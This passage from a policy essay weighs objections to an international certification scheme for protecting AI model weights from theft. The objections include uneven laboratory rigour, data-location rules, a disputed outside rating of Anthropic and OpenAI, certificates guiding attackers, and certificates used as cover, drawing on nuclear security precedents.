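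*Uneven rigour at higher grades.* Common Criteria members found that the same grade could mean different things for different products, and a national laboratory might also be more lenient than its foreign counterparts. The dummy file gives all testers the same target, and two laboratories should get similar figures for an outbound data limit. But the result is the same whether a weak team or a strong one fails to steal the file. The second assessor reduces this problem at the state tier, but nothing does so at the syndicate tier, where a lenient national laboratory could go unnoticed for years. Repeating a random tenth of the syndicate tests would help, though each government would have to admit foreign testers to some of its sites. The top tier avoids arguments about grades but relies on declarations that cautious and boastful governments may write very differently.

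*A location requirement.* European governments have argued over whether cloud data should stay on European soil. The scheme certifies how well weights are protected, so a state could accept a foreign certificate and still require storage at home. This works for weights that a developer keeps in its own country. A storage rule may also make theft more likely, because every country with such a rule needs its own copy. If each site had an independent 5% chance of a theft in a given year, ten sites would have about a 40% chance of at least one. The scheme works much less well when a developer stores its weights in a rival's territory. A syndicate certificate would still give some evidence of protection against criminals there, but the greater danger would be that the host government orders the building opened. Even a state certificate could not cover that danger, because the testers look for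 ways around the defences, while the host could command the people who run them. The certificate would have to exclude the host government explicitly, and most developers would probably keep their best models elsewhere.

*A disputed outside rating.* In December 2026 reported reviews put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3, and Anthropic objected that the reviewers had lacked internal access. Under the scheme, each company would either hold a current syndicate certificate or not. If it did, critics could see the date and the tests, and a serious challenge could lead a second assessor to repeat the disputed part. Anthropic's published exclusions suggest that the tests against insiders would be the hardest for it to pass. The scheme works less well when a challenge rests on secret intelligence, because a government that knew a site was weak from its own spies inside would have good reason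 to say nothing. Some of the December criticism also concerned how much protection governments should demand, which a certificate can't settle. According to Faisal, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more about security and should be required to.

### Certificates as a guide for attackers

A list of certified sites might help thieves choose targets, because they could concentrate on sites without state certificates and watch for certificates that had lapsed. AI makes this objection more serious. In 2025, Lackner and Kara discussed similar risks with nuclear security experts and AI developers at workshops funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The participants worried that AI models could combine scattered public records to find the weakest nuclear site, fill in redacted passages and infer details of one site from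 others of the same design. Some questioned how much the newest models added, because older software could also sift large amounts of data.

Governments could limit what the scheme reveals by exchanging certificates privately, omitting site names and leaving the detailed findings with the assessors. This would help against criminals, who would then have to discover each site's standing for themselves. It would help less against a rival state, which would receive the certificates. But a capable intelligence service would probably learn more from its own probing than from a tier and a date, and newspapers have already published ratings of two leading companies. The objection is therefore a good reason to withhold test reports but a weaker reason to reject certificates altogether. It matters most at the state tier, where a rival could infer from a refusal to renew that a site it wanted to enter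 had probably become easier to attack.

### Certificates as cover

A weak certificate might also protect its holder from criticism. A company with a syndicate certificate could advertise its models as secure, and a government could cite the certificate when others asked for more. The IAEA's 2017 nuclear security mission to China shows how this can happen. The agency announced afterwards that China maintained "strong and sustainable" nuclear security, and a Chinese official welcomed the report as an independent review. Nuclear Engineering International noted that the announcement gave no details of the recommendations. China may well have deserved the praise, but outsiders could not tell how serious the remaining problems were.

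Clear wording would reduce the risk. A syndicate certificate could state on its first page that the site had not been shown to withstand an attack by a government. Governments could also require a tier above syndicate for models capable enough to greatly help a rival state. Each government would still have to decide which models those were, and it might set the threshold just above its own company's best model.

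This objection applies most strongly to the top tier, because a declaration is easy to make and a host can choose its best site for a visit. American visitors to foreign nuclear sites found shortcomings often enough to show that promises need checking. Without a right of access, a rival should treat a top-tier declaration as a political commitment and plan as though the weights could still be stolen.
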